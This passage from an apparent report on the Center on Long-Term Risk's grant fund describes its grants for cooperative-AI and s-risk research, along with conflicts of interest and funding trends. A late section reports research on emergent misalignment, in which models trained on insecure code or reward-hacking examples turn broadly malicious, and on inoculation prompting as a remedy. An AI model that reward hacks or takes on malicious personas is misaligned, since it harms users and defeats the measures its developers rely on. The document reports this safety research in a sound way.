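At least one paper, *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025), acknowledges funding from the Effective Altruism Foundation and the US National Science Foundation. The researchers built a negotiation game in which two players divide five to seven items of three types. Each player has private values for the items and a private payoff if the talks fail, and may reveal whether that payoff is high or low. The players take turns to make an offer, accept one or walk away, for up to five rounds.

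Konicki and colleagues asked which equilibrium a new strategy should train against. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that no player would have reason to carry out. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats, because the players' strategies must also form an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game. In the negotiation game, training against subgame perfect equilibria brought regret close to zero faster, but only when the model grew at a moderate rate. Results were less consistent at faster and slower rates. Konicki and colleagues suggest that equilibria with empty threats may be easy to exploit in the full game, which would make them poor choices to train against.

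They published their code, so the grant produced an environment and algorithms of the kind the managers wanted. A follow-up, *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), acknowledges only the National Science Foundation. It tests an even stricter equilibrium, which also specifies what each player believes about facts it cannot see, and finds no clear advantage in the negotiation game.

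Both papers measure success by low regret, which is compatible with bad deals. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023), which Wellman co-wrote with researchers outside the project, is closer to CLR's interest in cooperation, although it is unclear whether the fund's money contributed. The researchers had AI agents negotiate with 129 people over items worth 10 in total to each side. An agent that learned by playing against itself averaged 6.50, and the people it negotiated with averaged 5.86. An agent that the researchers selected for fairness averaged 5.98, and people averaged 7.39 against it. The average for both sides was then 6.69, close to the 6.93 that people averaged when they negotiated with each other.

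### Programs that read each other

In May 2021, the fund gave Nisan Stiennon $81,000 to spend a year on theory instead of working in industry. He wanted to prove theorems about agents that can read each other's source code, in order to define precisely what it means for two agents to cooperate.

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the basic model, the program game, in 2004. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing a move. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players might lose 1 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. In the ordinary one-shot game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both submit the same program, which cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both programs cooperate and each player loses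 1. If one player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect and the player who switched would lose at least 2, so neither has a reason to change.

This kind of cooperation is fragile. If one programmer adds a blank line, the programs are no longer identical and both defect, although both programmers wanted to cooperate. A more tolerant program could simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would go on simulating each other forever. Clifton also notes that a robot's code might return "cooperate" while the robot presses the button for "defect", so the other side would need proof that the code controls the action.

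According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the aim was to build agents that reliably cooperate with any other agent that is trying to cooperate. But "trying to cooperate" is hard to define without circularity. To decide whether agent B is trying, agent A must know how B treats agents that are trying, which depends on whether B thinks A is one of them. It is also unclear whether a program counts as trying if it cooperates with its own copies but exploits any program that cooperates unconditionally. In a negotiation, two agents may both be trying to reach an agreement and still insist on different ones.

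Stiennon proposed to use reflective oracles and domain theory. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Domain theory is a branch of mathematics that can give meaning to programs defined in terms of themselves. The managers considered his question central to CLR's agenda and thought there was a good enough chance of progress, but they were unsure whether these were the right methods. CLR's list includes no result for the grant.

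### Students and a search for scenarios

The fund spent more on four graduate students than on the Michigan project. Johannes Treutlein received the most, $144,579 in three payments, for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto. He planned to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, following that part of Clifton's agenda. The first award covered tuition and living costs, including a flat near the university to save him time. The fund then paid him for several more months when he delayed the course because of the pandemic, and for another seven months when he extended it to two years.

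The managers praised his academic record and his earlier work on decision theory, but said he did not intend to make s-risks his main subject. He was a former CLR employee, and two of the three managers who approved the first two payments had worked with him. The managers defended the conflict of interest as they had in Tobias Pulver's case.

Caspar Oesterheld, who had first proposed surrogate goals, received $100,000 in two equal parts while he was a doctoral student at Duke University. The money was meant to give him more time for research and let him visit collaborators more often. He had worked for CLR's predecessor. CLR did not mention this in its explanation of the grant, although it had disclosed the same kind of tie for Treutlein.

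Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer had already presented *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game-playing* at a 2020 workshop. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. This generalises the idea behind surrogate goals. The paper came before the grant, so it is evidence of why the managers backed him, not a result of the grant. They expected him to move to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that focused on his research priorities.

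Anthony DiGiovanni received $83,343 over three semesters of his doctorate in statistics at the University of Michigan, so that he would not have to work as a teaching assistant. The first semester cost the fund $36,081, of which $10,800 was for living expenses and the rest for tuition. DiGiovanni estimated that this would free about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks, or 225 hours, at about $160 an hour. The managers also thought the teaching job would be much worse for his career, and his supervisor agreed. Without that benefit, the grant would have been an expensive way to buy research time. DiGiovanni had impressed the managers when he applied for CLR's summer fellowship, and he later wrote the *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

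Rory Svarc's grant cost less for the time it was expected to free up. He received $28,528 during a master's degree in economics at Birkbeck College in London, and estimated that the grant would save him 45 hours of paid work a week. He could not get a student loan because this was his second graduate degree. The managers doubted that he would save so many hours but thought the grant worthwhile because he could use the time to prepare for s-risk research. In 2021, he joined CLR's summer fellowship.

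Researchers had proposed several ways to make groups of AI systems safe, but had said little about which catastrophes each proposal would prevent, or what a "safe" agent would look like in those situations. Much of the new strategy depended on answering these questions. Samuel Martin, who had a background in multi-agent reinforcement learning, received $78,165 for 15 months to connect the proposals to particular scenarios. The managers began with three months and renewed the grant twice. In January 2023, the fund gave him another £26,000 to link current multi-agent research to s-risk scenarios. CLR's grant list describes the purpose of these grants but no finished work, so it doesn't show whether he succeeded.

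### New managers and a much larger funder

All three original managers stepped down during 2021. Emery Cooper replaced Lukas Gloor, Stefan Torges replaced Jonas Vollmer, and Tobias Baumann replaced Brian Tomasik. Linh Chi Nguyen joined as a fourth manager. A majority now required three votes, which made it harder for two colleagues to approve a grant to someone they knew. Cooper and Torges worked at CLR, and Baumann and Nguyen sat on its board, so the changes did not bring in outsiders.

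By then, CLR staff were also advising the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). In its *Fundraiser 2020*, CLR described CERR as a new foundation that would use all its funds, about $45 million, to reduce s-risks. The CLR Fund held just over 1% of that at the time. CLR said the fund would operate independently of CERR, although CERR also agreed to help pay for CLR itself.

According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry, CERR was a Swiss nonprofit that began in 2019. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million, and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. According to the forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, it aims to reduce existential risks from conflict and catastrophic misuse of AI, and to improve the welfare of AI systems. It made about $30 million in grants in 2025, many times what the CLR Fund has given in total.

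In May 2021, CERR committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, which is separate from CLR and does not focus on s-risks. The foundation funds research to help advanced AI cooperate in ways that benefit everyone. Its founders were concerned about a range of catastrophic risks. Like Clifton, the foundation worries that cooperative abilities could be misused, since an agent that understands others well may be better at deceiving them, and one that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. It therefore tries to support work that improves cooperation more than it improves the ability to deceive or threaten.

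The three organisations have nevertheless shared some people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's first prospective trustees included Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired CLR's board, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Clifton is now a trustee of the foundation and a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the foundation's first technical report, lists Clifton, Oesterheld, Wellman and Paolo Bova among its co-authors.

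The larger funders also supported researchers whom the CLR Fund had backed, or their close collaborators. The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, according to its *Announcements*, was $500,000 for Conitzer's new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, with another $3 million from CERR. This was evidently the lab that the CLR Fund's managers expected Oesterheld to join. For 2024 to 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded Mithun Chakraborty and Wellman $347,424, nearly $100,000 more than the CLR Fund had given Michigan, for a new project to measure how cooperative AI agents are by the outcomes they produce for everyone involved.

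## Smaller grants to individuals, 2022 to 2026

Every grant that the fund first paid after 2021 went to an individual. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists 26 such grants. The largest is $85,144, about a third of what the University of Michigan received, and half were worth roughly £9,000 or less. CLR describes each grant in one line and has not published the managers' reasons, although it did so for earlier grants.

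### How the fund works now

CLR registered as a British charity in July 2021 and took over its work from EAF over the following months. The CLR Fund is now a restricted fund in CLR's accounts, so CLR may spend the money only on grants. At first CLR could either pay a grant itself or advise EAF to pay it. EAF began winding up in 2024 and passed its remaining donations for this work to CLR, which has paid all grants since late that year.

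People can apply at any time. Universities may charge overheads of up to 10% of a project's direct costs. The fund may not make grants to CLR or its affiliated projects.

Linh Chi Nguyen last took part in a grant in November 2022. Since then the managers have been Tobias Baumann, Emery Cooper and Stefan Torges. CLR's list of grants names Torges as a decision-maker on every grant up to March 2026, although Granted AI's *Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) Fund*, a copy of an earlier version of the fund's page, names CLR's managing director Tristan Cook in his place. According to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* for 2023, Torges left his job as director of operations that June and joined the board in July. Cooper was a lead researcher at CLR until August and later moved to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon.

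So none of the three managers is on CLR's staff any more. But Baumann is also a CLR trustee, and now that there are only three managers again, the two who are trustees can approve a grant on their own.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2022 set aside £150,000 for the fund's grants and assumed £160,000 of income. By the end of that year, CLR had received £118,787 for the fund and spent none of it, because EAF was still paying the grants. The fund's balance was £128,044 at the end of 2023. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) show that in 2024 the fund took in £136,949, spent £137,486 and finished with £127,507. Its grants made up about 6% of CLR's spending that year.

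CLR's own finances were less steady. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) reported a sudden shortfall, which it attributed only to "recent events". CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts so that the money would last six months. CLR could not use the restricted fund to fill the gap.

### Degrees and careers

Well over half of the money since 2022 has paid for study. Timothy Chan received the most. In July 2021 the fund gave him $6,393 to move from Hong Kong to Beijing for four months and work alongside people interested in global priorities. The managers thought he was seriously committed to reducing s-risks and hoped the stay would shape his career. A year later they gave him $85,144 for a master's in computer science for graduates of other subjects. In July 2024 he received £9,000 for a joint project on "model punitive evals", presumably tests of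 how readily AI models punish.

Sylvester Kollin received £39,180 in 2024 for a master's in the philosophy of science at the London School of Economics. He had been a CLR summer fellow in 2022, and in 2023 the fund paid him £3,000 for independent research on decision theory. Part of that research was on updatelessness, the policy of acting on the plan one would have chosen before learning anything.

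Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor pays an agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over $100 after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, handing over $100 gains the agent nothing. An updateless agent still hands it over, because before the toss the plan to do so was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Kollin's project also dealt with "unawareness", which makes this harder because an agent that had never imagined such a predictor has no earlier plan to follow. That year he co-wrote the post *Open-minded updatelessness* with two CLR researchers. CLR counts the post among its own research, and it is uncertain whether the grant helped pay for it.

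Eleos Citrini received $38,511 for a Cambridge degree in the ethics of AI, and Julia Karbing received £10,355 for a doctorate on machine learning and the safety of systems with several agents. Two students who asked CLR not to name them received $60,911 in total, so outsiders cannot check whether the fund's managers had any connection to them.

Many recipients first took part in CLR's summer fellowship, which involves about two months of work on a supervised project. Karbing, for example, was a fellow in 2021. The fund therefore still depends heavily on CLR's network, as it did when it paid former staff.

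The managers also made a few small grants to help people with their careers. An anonymous recipient got $7,200 in 2021 and Miranda Zhang got $4,900 in 2022 to think about what to do next. Winston Oswald-Drummond received $7,000 in December 2021 to hire a college consultant for six months. The managers expected this to improve his chances of transferring to a top university, and thought a better degree might help him make important contributions later. CLR hired him as its community manager two years later. The managers seem to have judged his commitment correctly, but his hiring doesn't show whether the consultant helped.

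### Short research projects

The fund's largest research grant of this period was £43,000 to Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea in August 2022. It paid for a year's work on short AI timelines, the possibility that very capable AI will arrive soon. Nandi Schoots received £9,060 for three months' work on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules when more complicated ones fit the data equally well.

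Anton L. received the same amount for two months' work on how much people who are unsure about ethics should care about s-risks, a question closer to the fund's purpose. Suppose someone has 10% confidence in a moral view on which work on s-risks is worth 30 times as much as the best alternative, and 90% confidence in a view on which it is worth half as much. Weighting each view by confidence gives 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.45, so work on s-risks is worth 3.45 times as much as the alternative on average. A person who followed only the more likely view would choose the alternative. The average assumes that value can be compared across the two views, which many philosophers doubt.

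Two more projects were about infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how agents should learn in a world too complicated for them to model fully. Lukas Holter Melgaard received £9,600 in 2022 to summarise it. In 2023 Paul Rapoport received $9,000 for research that he wrote up as *Infra-bayesian Agents Play Population Games for Fabulous Prizes*.

An ordinary Bayesian agent considers hypotheses that each give exact probabilities for what will happen. If the world contains other agents as complicated as this one, all the hypotheses it can work with may be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some probabilities open, and the agent then picks the action with the best guaranteed expected result.

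For example, an agent can take 3 units, or bet that another agent will cooperate and win 10 if it does. It knows only that the chance of cooperation is between 20% and 70%. The bet's expected value could be as low as 2, so an infra-Bayesian agent takes the 3 units. A Bayesian agent that settled on 45% would bet, because it would expect to win 4.5 on average. AI systems that bargain with each other would often face this kind of uncertainty, which may be why the managers were interested.

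Some grants were much smaller. Hein de Haan received €2,500 in 2024 for research on "Timeless Sentientism". In 2026, Matt Hampton received $5,000 to model the conditions that particular harmful scenarios would require, and Tim Parker received £1,200 for research on acausal interactions between advanced AI agents. The fund's second grant, in 2018, was also on acausal interaction.

### Animals and digital minds

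The managers also continued to fund some work on animals. In November 2022, Gary O'Brien received £8,000 for a teaching buy-out in the last year of his doctorate, so that he could study the long-term future of wild animal suffering. Asher Soryl received $7,000, mainly to study the ethics of panspermia, or spreading life to other planets. If people seeded a lifeless planet and animals evolved there, suffering like that of wild animals on Earth might go on there for millions of years.

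The managers had planned to investigate the value of such work before making any second grant to Animal Ethics. CLR has not reported whether they did so before funding O'Brien and Soryl. But O'Brien and Soryl were doing academic research, so their grants carried less risk of encouraging careless activism.

Ali Ladak received £18,000 in December 2024 for the final year of a doctorate on the moral psychology of animals and digital minds. Researchers in this field study how people decide which beings deserve moral concern. The grant fits the interest in "moral circle expansion" that EAF had announced at the fund's launch.

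### Safe Pareto improvements

In September 2023 the fund paid $15,277 to release Nathaniel Sauerberg from teaching, so that he could study safe Pareto improvements "enabled by cryptographic commitment". A year later it gave Sung En Chiang £2,000 to study "the cheating problem" in the same approach.

An ordinary compromise replaces the result of a dispute with something between what the two sides want. Suppose two AI systems both want a resource worth 10, and each can insist on having it or yield. If only one insists, it gets all 10. If both yield, they get 5 each. If both insist, they fight, and each loses 20. A rule that they always share equally would prevent the fight, but a system that expected the other to yield would have a reason to refuse the rule, because it would get 5 instead of 10.

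A safe Pareto improvement replaces the fight with a less harmful outcome and leaves the bargaining and every other result unchanged. For example, the two systems might agree that if both insist, they will destroy the resource and accept a small penalty, so that each loses 1 instead of 20. Each system does at least as well as before in every case, so neither needs to know how tough the other is or agree with its idea of fairness.

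This assumes that the systems insist no more often than before. In the original game, when both follow the same equilibrium strategy, each insists 20% of the time and averages 4. If they kept insisting at that rate with the harmless substitute, each would average 4.76. But the substitute makes insisting much less dangerous. If both systems adjust to the new penalty, each will insist about 83% of the time and average 0.83, which would leave both worse off than if they had made no agreement.

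CLR's entry for Chiang's grant doesn't define the cheating problem, but one form may be a system accepting the substitute and then secretly bargaining harder because it has less to lose.

Cryptographic commitment might help with that. A system publishes a code that fixes its choice without revealing it, and later publishes the choice so that others can check it against the code. Both systems could commit in this way to insisting or yielding while a real fight was still possible, then agree on the substitute, then reveal their choices. Neither could become tougher after the agreement. But a system that foresaw the agreement could still commit to a tougher choice in advance, so the incentive to do so would remain.

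It is hard to tell how much either grant achieved, since CLR names no publication from them. According to Clifton (2023), Sauerberg and Caspar Oesterheld worked with CLR on surrogate goals, a special case of safe Pareto improvements, and on how to make them credible, for instance by monitoring the computing power that AI systems use. They also looked for cases in which AI systems would not adopt such goals without help, because the work would make no difference if the systems adopted them anyway.

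CLR kept most of its research on this subject private. It publishes less than it could because it thinks drawing attention to s-risks may be harmful. Its public work includes *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé wrote as CLR researchers.

In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) said it had begun drafting policies that would make advanced AI systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, and planned to propose them to AI companies. It was also studying when promoting the idea might undermine it.

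### Experiments on language models

In 2022, CLR began to test language models for traits relevant to cooperation, and the fund's grants gradually shifted toward similar work. In May 2024, EAF paid its last listed grant, £3,200 to Niels Warncke for a project with CLR staff before he joined CLR as a fellow. Dylan Xu received $3,000 for the same purpose in July.

These two grants come close to the limit of the fund's rules. They went to individuals, which the rules allow, but paid them to work with CLR's staff shortly before they joined CLR's own programme. Donors could judge this better if the managers had discussed it in public, as they did with the grants to former staff in 2019 and 2020. The connection with Warncke proved useful for CLR, at least, because by the end of 2025 he was leading its research on language models.

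Much of that research concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained on insecure computer code may give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. CLR researchers contributed to the original paper on the effect and helped show that it can also arise when a model learns from examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task measures success. In a further case study, the effect appeared even though the training examples contained no bad behaviour.

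The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks of these results in terms of personas, the characters a model can take on. It considers malicious personas especially worrying for s-risks. A malicious AI system might try to cause suffering, whereas one that merely ignores people's interests would cause it only when this served its goals.

CLR also led work on a partial remedy, inoculation prompting. Developers take training examples that show an unwanted behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and add an instruction asking for it. The model can then learn to behave that way when asked rather than in general, so the behaviour should appear less often once developers remove the instruction. Anthropic found that the method also limits the wider misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

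The CLR Fund paid for very little of this work. Its only listed grant for research on emergent misalignment is $1,300 to Anders Cairns Woodruff in October 2025, several months after the original paper, to study causes and remedies. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute gave grants for CLR's experiments on whether competitive games make models spiteful.

### The fall in grants

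The table lists all instalments of a grant under the year of the first payment, so the money Johannes Treutlein received in 2022 appears under 2020.

| Year | Grants | Dollars | Pounds | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | $53,450 | – | – |
| 2019 | 6 | $223,247 | – | – |
| 2020 | 5 | $353,942 | – | – |
| 2021 | 7 | $530,819 | – | – |
| 2022 | 8 | $97,044 | £78,720 | – |
| 2023 | 5 | $62,788 | £29,000 | – |
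| 2024 | 10 | $63,911 | £81,735 | €2,500 |
| 2025 | 1 | $1,300 | – | – |
| 2026 | 2 | $5,000 | £1,200 | – |
| **Total** | **46** | **$1,391,501** | **£190,655** | **€2,500** |

The list does not fully match the accounts of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). For 2023, CLR reported three grants of its own and four by EAF, while the list has two by CLR and three by EAF. The EAF amounts match almost exactly, but CLR reported spending £31,533 on its own grants, about twice the total for the two on the list. One of CLR's examples was a travel grant for an independent researcher to spend time in London, which matches no 2023 entry on the list.

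For 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) again reported three grants of its own and four by EAF, while the list shows nine by CLR and one by EAF. This time the reported total for CLR's own grants, £128,874, is close to the total for the nine on the list. The trustees may have mistakenly copied the numbers of grants from the previous year's report.

The fund made ten grants in 2024 and only three from the start of 2025 to late 2026. CLR has not explained the drop. A lack of money probably did not cause it, because the fund still had £127,507 at the end of 2024 and the three later grants totalled only about £6,000.

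CLR's executive director stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors left in August. CLR said that staff departures had "significantly affected" its community building, and that it gave most of that work a lower priority during the change of leadership. Its review of 2022 had listed the fund's grants under community building, so the same disruption may have slowed the fund. Fewer good applicants may also have come forward, or the managers may have become more selective. CLR has published no application numbers that would help decide between these explanations.
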